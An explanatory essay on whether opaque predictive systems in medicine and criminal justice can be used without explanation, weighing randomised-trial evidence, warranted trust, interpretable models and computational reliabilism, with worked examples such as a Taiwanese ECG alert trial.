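# When predictive systems can be used without explanation: tested results, warranted trust and aligned interests

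## What an opaque predictive system is, and what an explanation would add

A predictive system is a model that turns data about a case into a score, class or recommendation that somebody uses in a decision. Hospitals use such systems to identify patients who may get worse, banks to decide on loans, courts to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and child protection agencies to choose which reports to investigate. Many of these systems are opaque, meaning that nobody can give a usable account of why the system produced a particular output for a particular person. Doctors, lawyers, philosophers and economists disagree about when people should accept decisions based on such outputs.

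One example is a hospital alert tested in Taiwan. In the trial, 39 doctors treated 15,965 adults who needed an electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity. For about half of these patients, a neural network (a model that learns a very large number of numerical settings from past data) also read the tracing and estimated the risk of death. If the risk was high, the doctor got a text message within minutes. According to *AI-Enabled Electrocardiogram Alert Intervention Reduces All-Cause Mortality* (Iapoce, 2024), the message identified the patient, mentioned a high risk of mortality and added: "Please intensively attend to the patient's conditions." It linked to the tracing and the score but gave no reason for the score. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (Lin, Liu, Tsai and colleagues, 2024) reports that 3.6% of the patients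 in the alert group died within 90 days, compared with 4.3% of the others. *Can EKGs read by AI save lives?* (Merschel, 2023) reports that fourteen military hospitals in Taiwan were using the system by late 2023.

The deciders are the hospital that adopts the alert and the doctor who acts on it. The developer is the National Defense Medical Center in Taipei, whose researchers built the network, and the person affected is the patient. All of them want the patient to live, which makes this case easier in one respect than a loan decision, where the lender and the applicant share fewer interests.

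### Where the opacity comes from

Cofone (2026), in *The Black Box is Usually a Choice*, separates three obstacles to understanding a predictive system and argues that each needs its own remedy. The first is complexity, which is the one people usually have in mind. A network can combine so many small calculations that even its developer cannot say in usable terms why one patient scored high. The second is secrecy, where someone has the information but withholds it. The third is that some systems are intelligible to a statistician but not to the patient, judge or lawyer who has to deal with them.

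The ECG alert has all of them. Lin's team published the code for training such a network but withheld the weights, the numerical settings the network learned in training, because the algorithm is proprietary. Even if the team released the weights, a cardiologist could not read them, and a machine-learning engineer could run the network but could not say why it flagged a given patient.

A disclosure order can remove secrecy but not much else. People who lack expertise still need someone to interpret what is disclosed, and disclosure doesn't make a system less complex. *Public Trust, Institutional Legitimacy, and the Use of Algorithms in Criminal Justice* distinguishes secrecy about the code from secrecy about the output's role in the final decision, and argues that disclosure could remedy both. Cofone describes a more limited order, in which a federal court in Minnesota told the insurer UnitedHealth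 in March 2026 to produce documents about nH Predict, a tool that predicted how long elderly patients would need care after a hospital stay. The order covered policies, training materials, staff performance records and the workings of an internal review board, but did not require the company to publish source code.

That last point is easy to overstate. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Transparency as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that the developer of even an inscrutable model can disclose its error rates and the character of its training data. With the weights of the ECG network, an outside team could run it on other patients and count its mistakes. Nobody would then know why it flagged a particular man, but they would know how often it is wrong about men like him. (The labels in this literature clash, incidentally: "technical opacity" means complexity to Cofone and Strandburg,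 and the ordinary reader's lack of training in *Public Trust*.)

### From the score to the decision

The network produces a score, and people have to decide which scores should trigger an alert. Lin and colleagues sent an alert when a patient's score exceeded 95% of the scores from a wider population. Hospital patients are sicker than that population, so more than 5% of them exceeded the threshold. *Heart-Risk Model Saves Lives* reports 8.9% in the alert group and 8.6% in the comparison group. A lower threshold would have caught more patients in danger but interrupted doctors unnecessarily more often, and facts about the heart can't settle which threshold is better.

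Chin Lin, who led the research, told Merschel that the team had not known how doctors should respond to an alert, so it asked them to take each one seriously and choose the care themselves.

Explaining an output differs from justifying a decision. *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine* (Holm, 2023) points out that a medical decision always needs premises about what matters to the patient. Its example is Hannah, a patient who may think a treatment very bad because it would end an activity she cares about. No statistical output, however accurate, contains that premise. Similarly, if an old man has refused intensive care, a complete explanation of his high score would not justify moving him there. Conversely, a doctor who has no idea why another patient's score is high can still argue that deaths fell when doctors received these alerts, that this patient wants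 treatment, and that closer monitoring will do him little harm. That argument is a justification even though it doesn't explain the score, but whether it is good enough is disputed.

### Interpretable models and post hoc explanations

There are two ways to get an explanation of an output. One is to use an interpretable model from the start, meaning one simple enough for a person to follow from input to output. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, give a deliberately naive example: a person's height in centimetres is 15 plus 1.1 times their weight in pounds. Someone who weighs 145 pounds should then be 174.5 cm tall, and anybody can see what the weight contributed. A real example is the National Early Warning Score used in hospitals, for which a nurse adds up points for pulse, breathing rate and other vital signs. Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024),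 in *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, compared it with five other scores over 362,926 patient encounters. They measured the probability that a patient who got worse had a higher score than one who did not, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The National Early Warning Score reached 0.831 and the best machine-learning model 0.895, so the interpretable score did worse, though by a fairly small margin.

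The other way is to keep the opaque model and add a post hoc explanation, a simplified account of what the model did. Babic and Cohen describe this with three functions. The true relation between the inputs and the outcome, which is unknown, is *g*, and the opaque model that estimates it is *f*. A post hoc method builds a simple function *h* that approximates *f* rather than *g*. The function *h* must also differ from *f* on some inputs, since if it matched *f* everywhere, one could discard *f* and use *h*.

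One popular method, LIME, settles for a good imitation near a single case. It takes altered versions of the patient's data, records the output of *f* for each, and looks for the simple *h* that minimises

L(*f*, *h*, π) + Ω(*h*)

Here L measures how badly *h* imitates *f* near this patient, π defines what counts as near, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. Babic and Cohen object that mathematics does not determine the choice of L, π or Ω. Two competent analysts could therefore give the same patient different explanations of the same score.

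Lin and colleagues did something of this kind for the network as a whole by training more familiar models to predict its scores from patient characteristics and standard ECG measurements, then ranking the inputs by importance. *ECG-surv*, which describes a similar mortality model, uses saliency maps to mark the parts of the tracing that most influence the estimate. The maps highlighted the P wave, the small bump before each main beat, and the region around it. A doctor learns from this where the network is sensitive, but not what about the P wave mattered. Holm reports the worry that clinicians will fill this gap with whatever they themselves find important. He does not think this is a decisive objection to post hoc methods, because the ideal gas law is also a simplification and explains a good deal about gases. But physicists have tested the gas law, and Holm concedes that post hoc methods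 still have to meet that standard.

### What people want explanations for

The most obvious use of an explanation is to catch errors. If a loose electrode distorted the tracing, a doctor who could see that the high score came from the distorted stretch would discount the score.

Few patients will want to contest an alert that brings them extra care, but Eric Loomis wanted to contest his risk score. A Wisconsin judge sentenced him to six years in prison after consulting COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk of reoffending. Loomis appealed because the program's method was a trade secret, and the state's supreme court upheld the sentence. *Public Trust* also mentions a New York prisoner who lost his parole after an error in the input data. He knew of the error but could not prove that it had changed the result, because he had no access to the algorithm.

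People also want explanations so that they can plan. An applicant who learns that she was refused a loan because of her debts can pay some of them off, but a patient who learns that a prediction was based on his P wave can't set out to change it. Others want to assign responsibility. If the network misses a patient who then dies, the family will ask whether the developer, the hospital or the doctor was at fault. Babic and Cohen argue that blame depends on the actual reasons for a decision, which an explanation made afterwards by imitating the system may not supply.

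Respect is the hardest of these purposes to achieve without an explanation. Holm borrows a case from the philosophers Bjerring and Busch, in which an opaque system recommends that a woman with breast cancer have both breasts removed. Her doctor can tell her that the system is very accurate but not why this treatment should do better than the alternatives, so they cannot really deliberate about it. This complaint would stand even if the system never made a mistake, and it is one source of the legal rights to explanation that some governments have adopted or proposed. Holm limits it to decisions that doctor and patient ought to share, and allows that in other cases proven accuracy may be enough.

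### How testing works

Validation means testing a system on cases that its developer did not use to build it. The simplest tests look only at the predictions. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system flags, and specificity is the share of everyone else that it correctly leaves alone. The review *Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care* gives figures for two systems that warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One, by Giannini and colleagues, had a sensitivity of 26% and a specificity of 98%. The other, by Yang and colleagues, had 90% and 64%. Now imagine 1,000 patients, of whom 100 will develop sepsis:

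| | Sepsis cases caught | Sepsis cases missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giannini's system | 26 | 74 | 18 |
| Yang's system | 90 | 10 | 324 |

Which of them a hospital should prefer depends on how much harm a missed case does and how many false alarms its staff will tolerate before they stop reading the alarms.

Good predictions don't help patients if doctors ignore them or respond badly. To find out whether patients do better, researchers run a randomised trial, in which chance decides who goes into which group, or arm. The arms then differ only by chance in age, illness and everything else, including things nobody thought to measure. In the Taiwanese trial, one arm had the alert and the other, the control arm, had ordinary care. The endpoint, the outcome that the trial was set up to compare, was death from any cause within 90 days. Out of every 1,000 patients in each arm, 36 died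 in the alert arm and 43 in the control arm.

A difference of seven deaths per thousand patients could be due to chance, so the trial's confidence interval matters. Lin and colleagues report a hazard ratio of 0.83, meaning that patients in the alert arm died at about 83% of the rate in the control arm, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.70 to 0.99. Roughly, the data fit a true reduction of anywhere from 1% to 30%. (Strictly, if researchers repeated the trial many times and computed an interval each time, 95% of those intervals would contain the true value.) A ratio of 1 would mean no effect, and this interval only just excludes it. *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, a trial of another ECG tool, found a ratio of 1.00 for deaths, with an interval from 0.84 to 1.17. It showed no reduction in deaths but did not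 rule out a modest one.

A trial can show that something works without showing why, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge about their own result. Rohan Khera, a Yale cardiologist outside the study, suggested to Merschel that the benefit may have come less from the predictions than from the extra time and testing flagged patients received. The control arm got no alerts of any kind, so the trial cannot separate these effects. This hardly matters to a patient in one of those hospitals, but it matters a great deal to a hospital choosing between the network and a simple points score, since a cruder prompt might have worked as well.

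### Three conditions for doing without an explanation

Writers on opaque systems propose three conditions under which a decider might use one without explaining its outputs. The first, tested results, requires that researchers have measured how the system's use affects people, ideally in a randomised trial, and found good effects. The second, warranted trust, requires good evidence that the decider is competent and will do what people rely on it to do. The third, aligned interests, requires that the decision rule that suits the decider is close to the one that suits the people affected.

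It is often unclear whether a condition is meant to be necessary, sufficient or merely helpful, in the sense that it strengthens a case resting on other things. Holm is unusually explicit about this. On what he calls the Validation View, a clinician may use an opaque output if the system has passed the tests that medicine applies to drugs and devices, some of which work by mechanisms that nobody understands. Testing is then sufficient, but this view leaves open whether it is necessary. On the Explanation View, an explanation is necessary. The two views conflict only over systems that are both opaque and well tested, such as the ECG alert.

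The other conditions are harder to classify. *Public Trust* counts an institution as fully trustworthy only if it is competent, its rules and incentives make it act as people count on it to, and it gives people adequate reason to believe both. The paper argues that opacity damages all three in criminal justice. If so, trust could not simply replace an explanation there. In *Unpacking the Black Box*, Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) show that restricting deciders to fully transparent models is inefficient as long as the misalignment of interests is limited and the best models are complex enough. Their result therefore depends on complexity as well as interests. The conditions also overlap, since good test results are evidence of competence, which trustworthiness requires.

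The ECG alert shows why the classification matters. The National Defense Medical Center gains nothing financially when Taiwan's military hospitals use the alert, but it has licensed the algorithm to a manufacturer, Quanta Computer, and thirteen of the researchers may profit from its use elsewhere. Suppose a private clinic abroad buys the alert, which works just as well there, and the clinic earns money from every extra test it orders. The clinic can use the alert on the same terms as the military hospitals if tested results are sufficient, but if warranted trust or aligned interests are also necessary, it still has to show its patients that it meets that condition.

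## The view that tested results are enough

On the Validation View, the private clinic would owe its patients good evidence that the alert works, but not an explanation of why it flagged a particular patient. That evidence would have to go beyond an accuracy figure from the developer's own hospital. Holm quotes supporters of the view who want tests on as many different populations as possible, evidence that patients do better, and evidence that the system does not disproportionately harm marginalised groups.

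### London's argument from medicine

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the view its best-known defence in 2019. He starts from what doctors already do. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) recount in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and have given lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain. They also cite the cardiologist Eric Topol's example of electroconvulsive therapy, which relieves severe depression although nobody knows why. Few people think doctors were wrong to use these treatments, so not knowing how a treatment works can't be enough to make its use unjustified.

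London then discusses cases where doctors did have an explanation. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because of a theory that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. The theory was plausible, but clinical trials eventually showed it was false. In another case, researchers gave beta-carotene to people at high risk of lung cancer, at a time when many experts expected large doses of vitamins to prevent disease. They stopped the trial early because the people taking beta-carotene developed lung cancer and died at higher rates than those who were not.

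London concludes that in medicine, though not in every field, a careful measurement of benefit is better evidence than a theory of why the benefit should occur. A structural engineer knows enough about loads and materials to rely on theory for a bridge nobody has built before. Doctors know much less about the causes of disease, and roughly nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval.

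If measured benefit ranks above explanation, a hospital that picks a simpler system over a more accurate one puts patients at risk, because some will go undiagnosed. London accepts that other benefits could make up for this, but he wants evidence of them. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models without such evidence "a lethal prejudice".

The comparison with drugs requires caution because an accurate predictive system can still mislead. A neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die ranked those with asthma as being at lower risk than average. They were, but only because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. Using the ranking to decide who could go home would have endangered them. London answers that the network correctly predicted the risk of death under the care patients normally received, and that the mistake would be to use it for a different decision.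 Regulators should therefore approve a system for a specific decision, much as they approve a drug for a specific condition.

Yoon, Torrance and Scheinerman (2021), in *Machine learning in medicine*, reply to London with the example of a classifier that told huskies from wolves in photographs. It made no mistakes, but somebody who looked at what it was using found that it only checked for snow in the background. Testing it on more photographs of the same kind would never have exposed the fault. A photograph of a wolf on grass would have exposed it without any explanation, but a tester would have had to think of trying one. Yoon and colleagues add that developers who can see such a fault can correct it on a computer, long before anybody pays for a trial. This is a good reason for developers to want explanations, but it doesn't show that a doctor needs one once the trial has gone well.

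US law sometimes accepts an explanation in place of testing. As Yoon and colleagues describe it, the 21st Century Cures Act exempts a good deal of medical software from the tests that devices must pass, provided that a professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation. If London is right, such a review is a poor substitute for testing. Surgeons who performed radical mastectomies could also review the basis for the operation and found it convincing, but trials later showed that patients survived no longer than they did after less extensive surgery.

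### Shah's version

Nigam Shah, a professor of medicine at Stanford, argues in Stanford HAI's *Should AI Models Be Explainable?* (2021) that "judicious testing should be enough" for predictive systems. Doctors routinely prescribe some 4,900 drugs, he says, without fully knowing how most of them work, because randomised trials have convinced them that the drugs help. He also compares predictive systems to the weather report, which people use without asking how the forecaster arrived at it.

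Shah also thinks an explanation can get in the way. One model that predicted deaths in hospital relied on signs such as a visit from a priest. A doctor who learned this might well dismiss the model, because a priest's visit doesn't cause death. But suppose a model has been right nine of the last ten times it predicted death within 24 hours. He argues that by then it is too late for treatment, so the doctor's job is to call the family, and the model's record is enough for her to do that.

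The weather comparison makes testing look easier than it is. Anybody can check yesterday's forecast by remembering whether it rained, and a forecast has no effect on the rain. But a doctor who acts on a warning may prevent the death the system predicted, and the warning then looks like a false alarm. Counting correct predictions is therefore a poor test of a system whose predictions people act on.

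Shah doesn't extend his argument to models that automatically deny people bail, loans, job interviews, housing or places on health care programmes. He thinks the law should require a causal explanation in these cases, to ensure that the decisions are fair. Since the list includes health care programmes, he is distinguishing models that advise a professional from models that refuse somebody something, and not simply medicine from everything else. Ordinary people may draw a similar distinction. Hatherley and colleagues cite a study of citizens' juries whose members were less likely to value interpretability over accuracy in health care than in other settings.

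### Whether people are any easier to understand

Another defence of opaque systems is that the people they assist or replace are opaque too. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that critics hold predictive systems to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent human decision-makers are. A judge can give reasons for a sentence but can't report how her brain weighed them, and people are often wrong about their own motives and invent reasons afterwards. London makes a similar point about doctors, who constantly adjust treatments for patients unlike those in the trials, relying on associations that nobody else can inspect.

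Zerilli and colleagues still want people to get explanations, of the kind that people give each other. They identify this kind using the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explaining behaviour by physics, by design, and by beliefs and desires. If Mary stayed in on Saturday because she had overspent that week and is saving for a house, her friends can understand her without an account of her neurons. Similarly, a driver with a high insurance quote could learn that her night-time trips raised it, without seeing the inside of the model. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022) gives a similar example of a hiring committee that tells a candidate his references were unconvincing without describing what happened in its members' heads.

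Young (2022) reports on research by the psychologist Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who think people demand more of algorithms than of humans because they wrongly believe they understand how humans decide.

The philosophers Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defend the stricter standard with the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, which killed 189 people. A faulty sensor sent the wrong angle to the aircraft's stability software, which pushed the nose down. Saying that the software "believed" the plane was climbing too steeply wouldn't help anybody prevent the next crash. Investigators needed to know that the design relied heavily on a single sensor. Günther and Kasirzadeh think it reasonable to hold programs to a stricter standard because engineers can usually inspect and change a program's design, which nobody can do with a brain. They also doubt that every network can be explained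 in terms of beliefs, since a network may recognise dogs by an arithmetical combination of pixel values for which no ordinary word exists.

Hill argues in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* that the same standard applies to people and predictive systems, namely whether the decider's hidden processes are stable, uniform and safe. Human brains evolved slowly and work similarly across people, so people can predict fairly well how others will go wrong. Predictive systems differ from one another in their data and goals, and they change quickly. A new one may, for example, discriminate in ways that nobody has seen before or thinks to look for. Hill thinks that if new kinds of human appeared who were as varied and changed as fast, nobody should entrust decisions to them either.

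Hill is probably right that familiarity matters, but the remedy may not have to be an explanation. If nobody knows how a new system fails, one way to find out is to run it on many thousands of varied cases. This is easier with a program than with a doctor, because a tester can give a fixed program the same case twice without the first run affecting the second. The husky classifier shows that the cases have to be varied in the right way.

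The opacity of human judgement only partly supports the Validation View. If patients may rely on a doctor who can't fully explain her judgement, then a missing explanation doesn't disqualify a decision-maker, but this doesn't show that good test results are enough to justify relying on one. Patients accept a doctor's hunches partly because she has training, colleagues who watch her and a licence she can lose, none of which is a test result.

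### What a trial licenses

Suppose that a hospital has run a good randomised trial. To see what the result entitles it to do, let Y(1) be a patient's outcome if the doctor has access to the system and Y(0) the same patient's outcome if the doctor doesn't. Score a cure as 1 and no cure as 0. Nobody ever observes both outcomes for one patient, but the difference between the average outcomes in the two arms estimates

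E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]

where E stands for the average over the patients. This quantity is the average effect of giving doctors access.

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, point out that a drug acts on the patient who takes it, while a decision tool's output affects the patient only through what the doctor does. A trial that gives doctors access to a system therefore tests the doctor and the system together. If it finds no benefit, the predictions may still have been good but delivered to the doctor in an unhelpful way.

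The average can also change as doctors get used to a system. Wang and Baiocchi separate the immediate effect of a doctor's first use from the habituation effect, the change caused by repeated use. The total effect at a given moment is the sum of the two. Suppose first use raises the cure rate by 6 points, but after some months doctors have begun to ignore the alerts, which lowers it by 5. A trial that measured only the total at that stage would show a gain of 1 point, and the hospital might abandon a system whose only fault was that its alerts came too often. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with such changes.

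Now take a trial with 1,000 patients in each arm, in which doctors cure 90% of patients with the system and 80% without it. The estimated effect is 10 percentage points. Its standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary by chance from one trial to another, is

√(0.9 × 0.1/1,000 + 0.8 × 0.2/1,000) ≈ 0.016

The 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 7 to 13 points. This is a strong result by the standards of medicine, and few people would want to withhold the system.

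But the same totals could arise as follows:

| | Patients in each arm | Cured without the system | Cured with the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group | 100 | 80 (80%) | 60 (60%) |
| Everyone else | 900 | 720 (80%) | 840 (93%) |
| All patients | 1,000 | 800 (80%) | 900 (90%) |

A tenth of the patients do much worse with the system, but the headline figure is exactly the same. If these are people with kidney disease, say, and the researchers recorded who had it, they can see the damage. The fall of 20 points has a confidence interval from about 8 to 32, so even 100 patients per arm are enough to detect it. If the researchers didn't record who had kidney disease, no analysis of the trial will reveal the harm. Recording everything only partly solves the problem, because researchers who compare the arms in twenty groups should expect about one to show an apparent effect by chance, even if the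 system does nothing.

Separating out the groups still doesn't reveal which individuals the system harmed. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, asks what share of people a change leaves worse off, which here means patients whom doctors would have cured without the system but fail to cure with it. If *p*₀ is the cure rate without the system and *p*₁ the rate with it, and the trial recorded nothing else about the patients, the share harmed lies somewhere between

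max(0, *p*₀ − *p*₁) and min(*p*₀, 1 − *p*₁)

If 80% of patients recover without the system and 90% recover with it, the share it harms could be anywhere from 0 to 10%. At one extreme, the system harms nobody and 100 more patients in every thousand recover. At the other, 200 patients in every thousand recover who would otherwise have stayed ill, and 100 who would have recovered don't. Both possibilities produce the same trial results, and Kallus proves that, except in special cases, researchers could not distinguish them even with unlimited data.

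Recording the group in the table narrows the range to between 2% and 10%, because at least 20% of that group, or 2% of all patients, must be worse off. Among everyone else, where the average effect is good, the share harmed could still be from zero to nearly 7%.

So the trial justifies the hospital in giving its doctors the system for patients like those in the trial, because more of them will recover, but it doesn't justify a doctor in telling a patient that the output is correct or that she isn't one of the people the system harms. A supporter of the Validation View can accept this, because the same is true of drugs. *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning* (2025) gives the example of a medicine that helps a group on average but harms some people in it. An explanation of the output wouldn't necessarily help either, since a doctor could know exactly why the system gave a patient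 a high score without knowing how she would have fared if it had given no score.

### Whether a simpler system might help more

Hatherley and colleagues turn London's phrase against him, arguing that a blanket preference for accuracy may also be a "lethal prejudice" because opacity can make doctors use even an accurate system badly. People sometimes show algorithm aversion, rejecting an algorithm's advice even when following it would give better results. Research has found this most often among experts, people who have seen the algorithm make a mistake, and people who find it opaque, and doctors often belong to all three groups.

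Suppose 100 patients on a ward are about to get worse. An opaque system flags 90 of them, but the doctors distrust it and act on half of its alerts, so 45 patients get help. A simpler system flags 80, but the doctors can see the reasons for its alerts and act on three-quarters of them, so 60 patients get help. Hatherley and colleagues think the extra help to patients could justify developers in building the simpler, less accurate system even if the doctors' distrust of the opaque one were mere prejudice. They also report the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's argument that interpretable models can often match opaque ones, in which case the hospital would lose no accuracy by choosing them.

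The objection is strong against anyone who treats accuracy as enough. It is weaker against London, because he also asks for trials that compare a system with standard care on outcomes that matter to patients. The results of such a trial would already reflect the effect of doctors ignoring alerts. If doctors distrust an opaque system so much that it does no good, the trial will show no benefit over standard care. Hatherley and colleagues allow that the benefits of opaque systems may eventually justify their use, so their disagreement with London is partly about what people should assume before the trial results are in.

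*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that tested a judge and a predictive system together. At bail hearings chosen at random, the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment, a set of scores for the risk that an arrested person will miss court or commit a new crime. A fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation for or against cash bail. The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 30% of about 940 hearings where the judge hadn't seen it, and in 24.5% of a similar number where the judge had. The recommendations had some influence, but they did not significantly improve the judge's ability to tell who needed cash bail. Following them automatically would have been worse, largely because they favoured cash bail for too many people who would have committed no crime if released without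 it.

The result also bears on the claim that people make better use of systems they understand. The assessment is about as simple as such tools get, with nine inputs covering age and criminal history, and it still didn't help. One simple tool in one county can't refute Hatherley and colleagues, who say only that interpretable systems will do better in some cases. But it does mean that a hospital or court can't assume a simple system will help, any more than it can assume an accurate one will.

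To settle the matter for a particular hospital, researchers would need a trial comparing ordinary care, care with the opaque system, and care with the best interpretable one. The Taiwanese trial of the ECG alert compared only the first two.

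## The view that warranted trust can replace explanation

Even a trial with all three arms would directly help only people who can understand its results. A patient who doesn't know what a hazard ratio is has to take somebody's word that the alert works. The philosopher John Hardwig argued in 1985 that this can be rational.

### Depending on experts

Hardwig imagines a layman who believes something because an expert does. The layman hasn't done the inquiry behind the belief and isn't competent to do it. He can't judge the expert's evidence and may not even understand how it supports the conclusion. Hardwig thinks the layman can still have a good reason for his belief if he has good reason to think the expert has good reasons. He would do worse to work the matter out himself. Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, notes that people depend on experts this way even when their lives are at stake,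 as when a family leaves home because forecasters expect a hurricane.

Ross thinks the same could hold for opaque predictive systems. On this account, people want transparency mainly because it helps them tell whether a system is trustworthy, so they could do without it if they had another way to tell. Patients already have a doctor's licence to go by, and bodies like medical licensing boards might provide something similar for predictive systems.

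Ross allows this only under three conditions, adapted from Hardwig's: neither people nor a transparent model has already done the task on the scale intended for the opaque system, no transparent model could do it in practice, and nobody can explain the opaque system satisfactorily in the time available. Ross expects these conditions to rule out many systems already in use. They may even rule out the ECG alert, since nobody has shown that a simpler model couldn't do its job.

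Trusting the ECG network also differs from trusting an expert. When a patient defers to a cardiologist, another cardiologist could usually follow the reasoning, so somebody has reasons for that particular conclusion. There may be nobody who has such reasons for a score from the network. People have at most good reason to think that the network's scores are usually informative, and they need a further argument to justify believing a particular score.

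Ross suggests that agreement between several opaque models, built differently and trained on different data, could provide some of the missing support. If five models are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right about 94% of the time. But if all five were trained on data from hospitals that sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, they may all rank those patients as low-risk, and their agreement would add no support. Ross also concedes that licensing bodies for human experts earned their reputation over a long time, and tentatively proposes counting a network's training epochs instead of years. That doesn't work, because an epoch is a pass through the same training data, and even a thousand passes don't test the network on new patients.

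### Relying on a thing and trusting a person

The philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trust from mere reliance by whether a failure would be a betrayal or only a disappointment. Kant's neighbours could set their clocks by his daily walk. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he wouldn't have betrayed them, because he had never committed to keeping time for them. Katherine Hawley based her account of trust on this kind of commitment. On her account, trusting somebody to do something means believing that they have a commitment to do it and relying on them to meet it.

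Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, describe trust in general as reliance plus an "extra factor", which different philosophers identify as goodwill, commitment or the right motives. A predictive system seems to have none of these. Joshua Hatherley therefore argues that medical AI can be reliable but not trustworthy. Mainz, in *Medical AI*, calls this argument influential but asks whether trust is really the issue.

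Some philosophers disagree with Hatherley. Starke and colleagues attribute a minimal kind of agency to AI systems by comparing them to a Berlin key, which its owner can't take out of the lock without locking the door. The key acts in a thin sense, because it helps to make people lock up. But nobody could hold a key to its obligations. Ferrario and colleagues say that a doctor begins to trust a system when she relies on it and no longer checks it. Durán and Pozzi object that people often rely on things without checking them. Most people do treat a thermometer that way, and they don't think it owes them anything.

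Other accounts place the trust in people. Philip Nickel holds that a doctor who gives a system some of her own discretion is trusting its designers through it, and that the obligation falls on them. Margit Sutrop goes further and says that talk of trusting AI is really about trusting the people and institutions that develop and use it. This seems right, and it helps keep them responsible for what the AI does. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson warns that companies may escape blame for their products by presenting them as able to bear responsibility themselves. A hospital that asks patients to "trust the AI" invites the same confusion about who is responsible.

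So a patient can rely on the ECG network, but she can trust only people and the institutions they run. She trusts the doctor to interpret the alert and the hospital to choose a reliable system and monitor it. She trusts the developer to report its results honestly, and the regulator to examine them before the product goes on sale. If the developer's figures are false and nobody checks them, a good doctor can't make up for that.

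### Computational reliabilism

The most detailed account of why anyone may believe an opaque output is computational reliabilism. Durán and Nico Formanek proposed it in 2018 for computer simulations, and Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, applied it to medicine. It descends from the philosopher Alvin Goldman's view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. In the computational version, a person is justified in believing a result if a reliable computational process produced it, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. The formal statement compares two probabilities:

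P(next results trustworthy | reliable process) > P(next results trustworthy | earlier results right by luck)

Durán and Jongsma illustrate this with "dose-AI", an imaginary opaque system that calculates chemotherapy doses. If dose-AI is reliable, medical staff are justified in believing that the dose it gives is right, although they can't say how the system arrived at it.

The inequality is easy to satisfy. A program that gave the right dose six times in ten would beat a lucky guesser who was right five times in ten, but no oncologist would use it. A system can also be right most of the time even though most of its alarms are false. Yang's sepsis system correctly classifies 666 of the imaginary 1,000 patients described earlier, but only 90 of its 414 alarms are genuine. A doctor who concluded from each alarm that the patient had sepsis would be wrong nearly four times in five. She would be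 justified in the weaker belief that a flagged patient is about twice as likely as the average patient to develop it. A reliabilist therefore has to specify which belief the system's record supports.

How could anyone know that dose-AI is reliable without looking inside it? Durán and Jongsma take over four indicators from the earlier work:

- Verification and validation. Verification compares the system's answers with known solutions, for example where doctors already have an agreed formula for the dose. Validation compares them with data from the world.
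- Robustness analysis, which tests whether a result reflects something real or is an artefact of the model. If the recommended dose doubled when a patient gained a kilogram, the model would be the likely culprit.
- A history of successful and unsuccessful implementations, which covers how well the design, coding and running of such systems have worked before.
- Expert knowledge, meaning the judgement of people who know the field and can assess what the system produces.

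Durán and Jongsma emphasize expert knowledge because reliability varies between hospitals. Their example is Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments, whose reliability differed between Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York and Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen. They add transparency as another indicator, but don't think it is enough on its own. A heat map that purports to show why an opaque system called a mole cancerous is itself the output of a program. If people should not believe a system until they can see inside it, they should also demand to see inside the program that drew the map, then inside any program used to explain that one, and so on without end.

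This regress is a good objection to accepting a heat map because it looks convincing. It is a weaker objection when someone tests the program that draws the maps, since testing can stop the regress there just as it is supposed to for dose-AI. The regress doesn't apply to an interpretable model like the National Early Warning Score, which needs no second program to explain it.

Durán and Pozzi later regrouped the indicators into three groups: the technical performance of the system, the scientific practice built into it, and the debate through which a community comes to accept its results. Their example of debate is baricitinib, an arthritis drug that a system from the company BenevolentAI identified as a possible treatment for COVID-19. Other researchers warned that it might increase herpes infections in some patients, and the team behind the suggestion agreed to be cautious with those patients.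 They could have this debate without examining the system's inner workings. Durán and Pozzi admit, however, that an assessor will rarely have every relevant indicator. They use the phrase "the tyranny of the few" for the risk that the few available indicators will then count for too much.

Being justified in believing a prediction isn't enough to decide how to act on it. Suppose a reliable system predicts that a premature baby will develop sepsis. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both groups believe the prediction and are trying to be safe. Durán and Jongsma conclude that a reliable output is necessary but not sufficient to justify acting on it, and that doctors must still deliberate, with the patient where possible. They also think doctors can be responsible for such decisions, just as they are when they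 use MRI scanners they couldn't explain.

### The dispute over reliability

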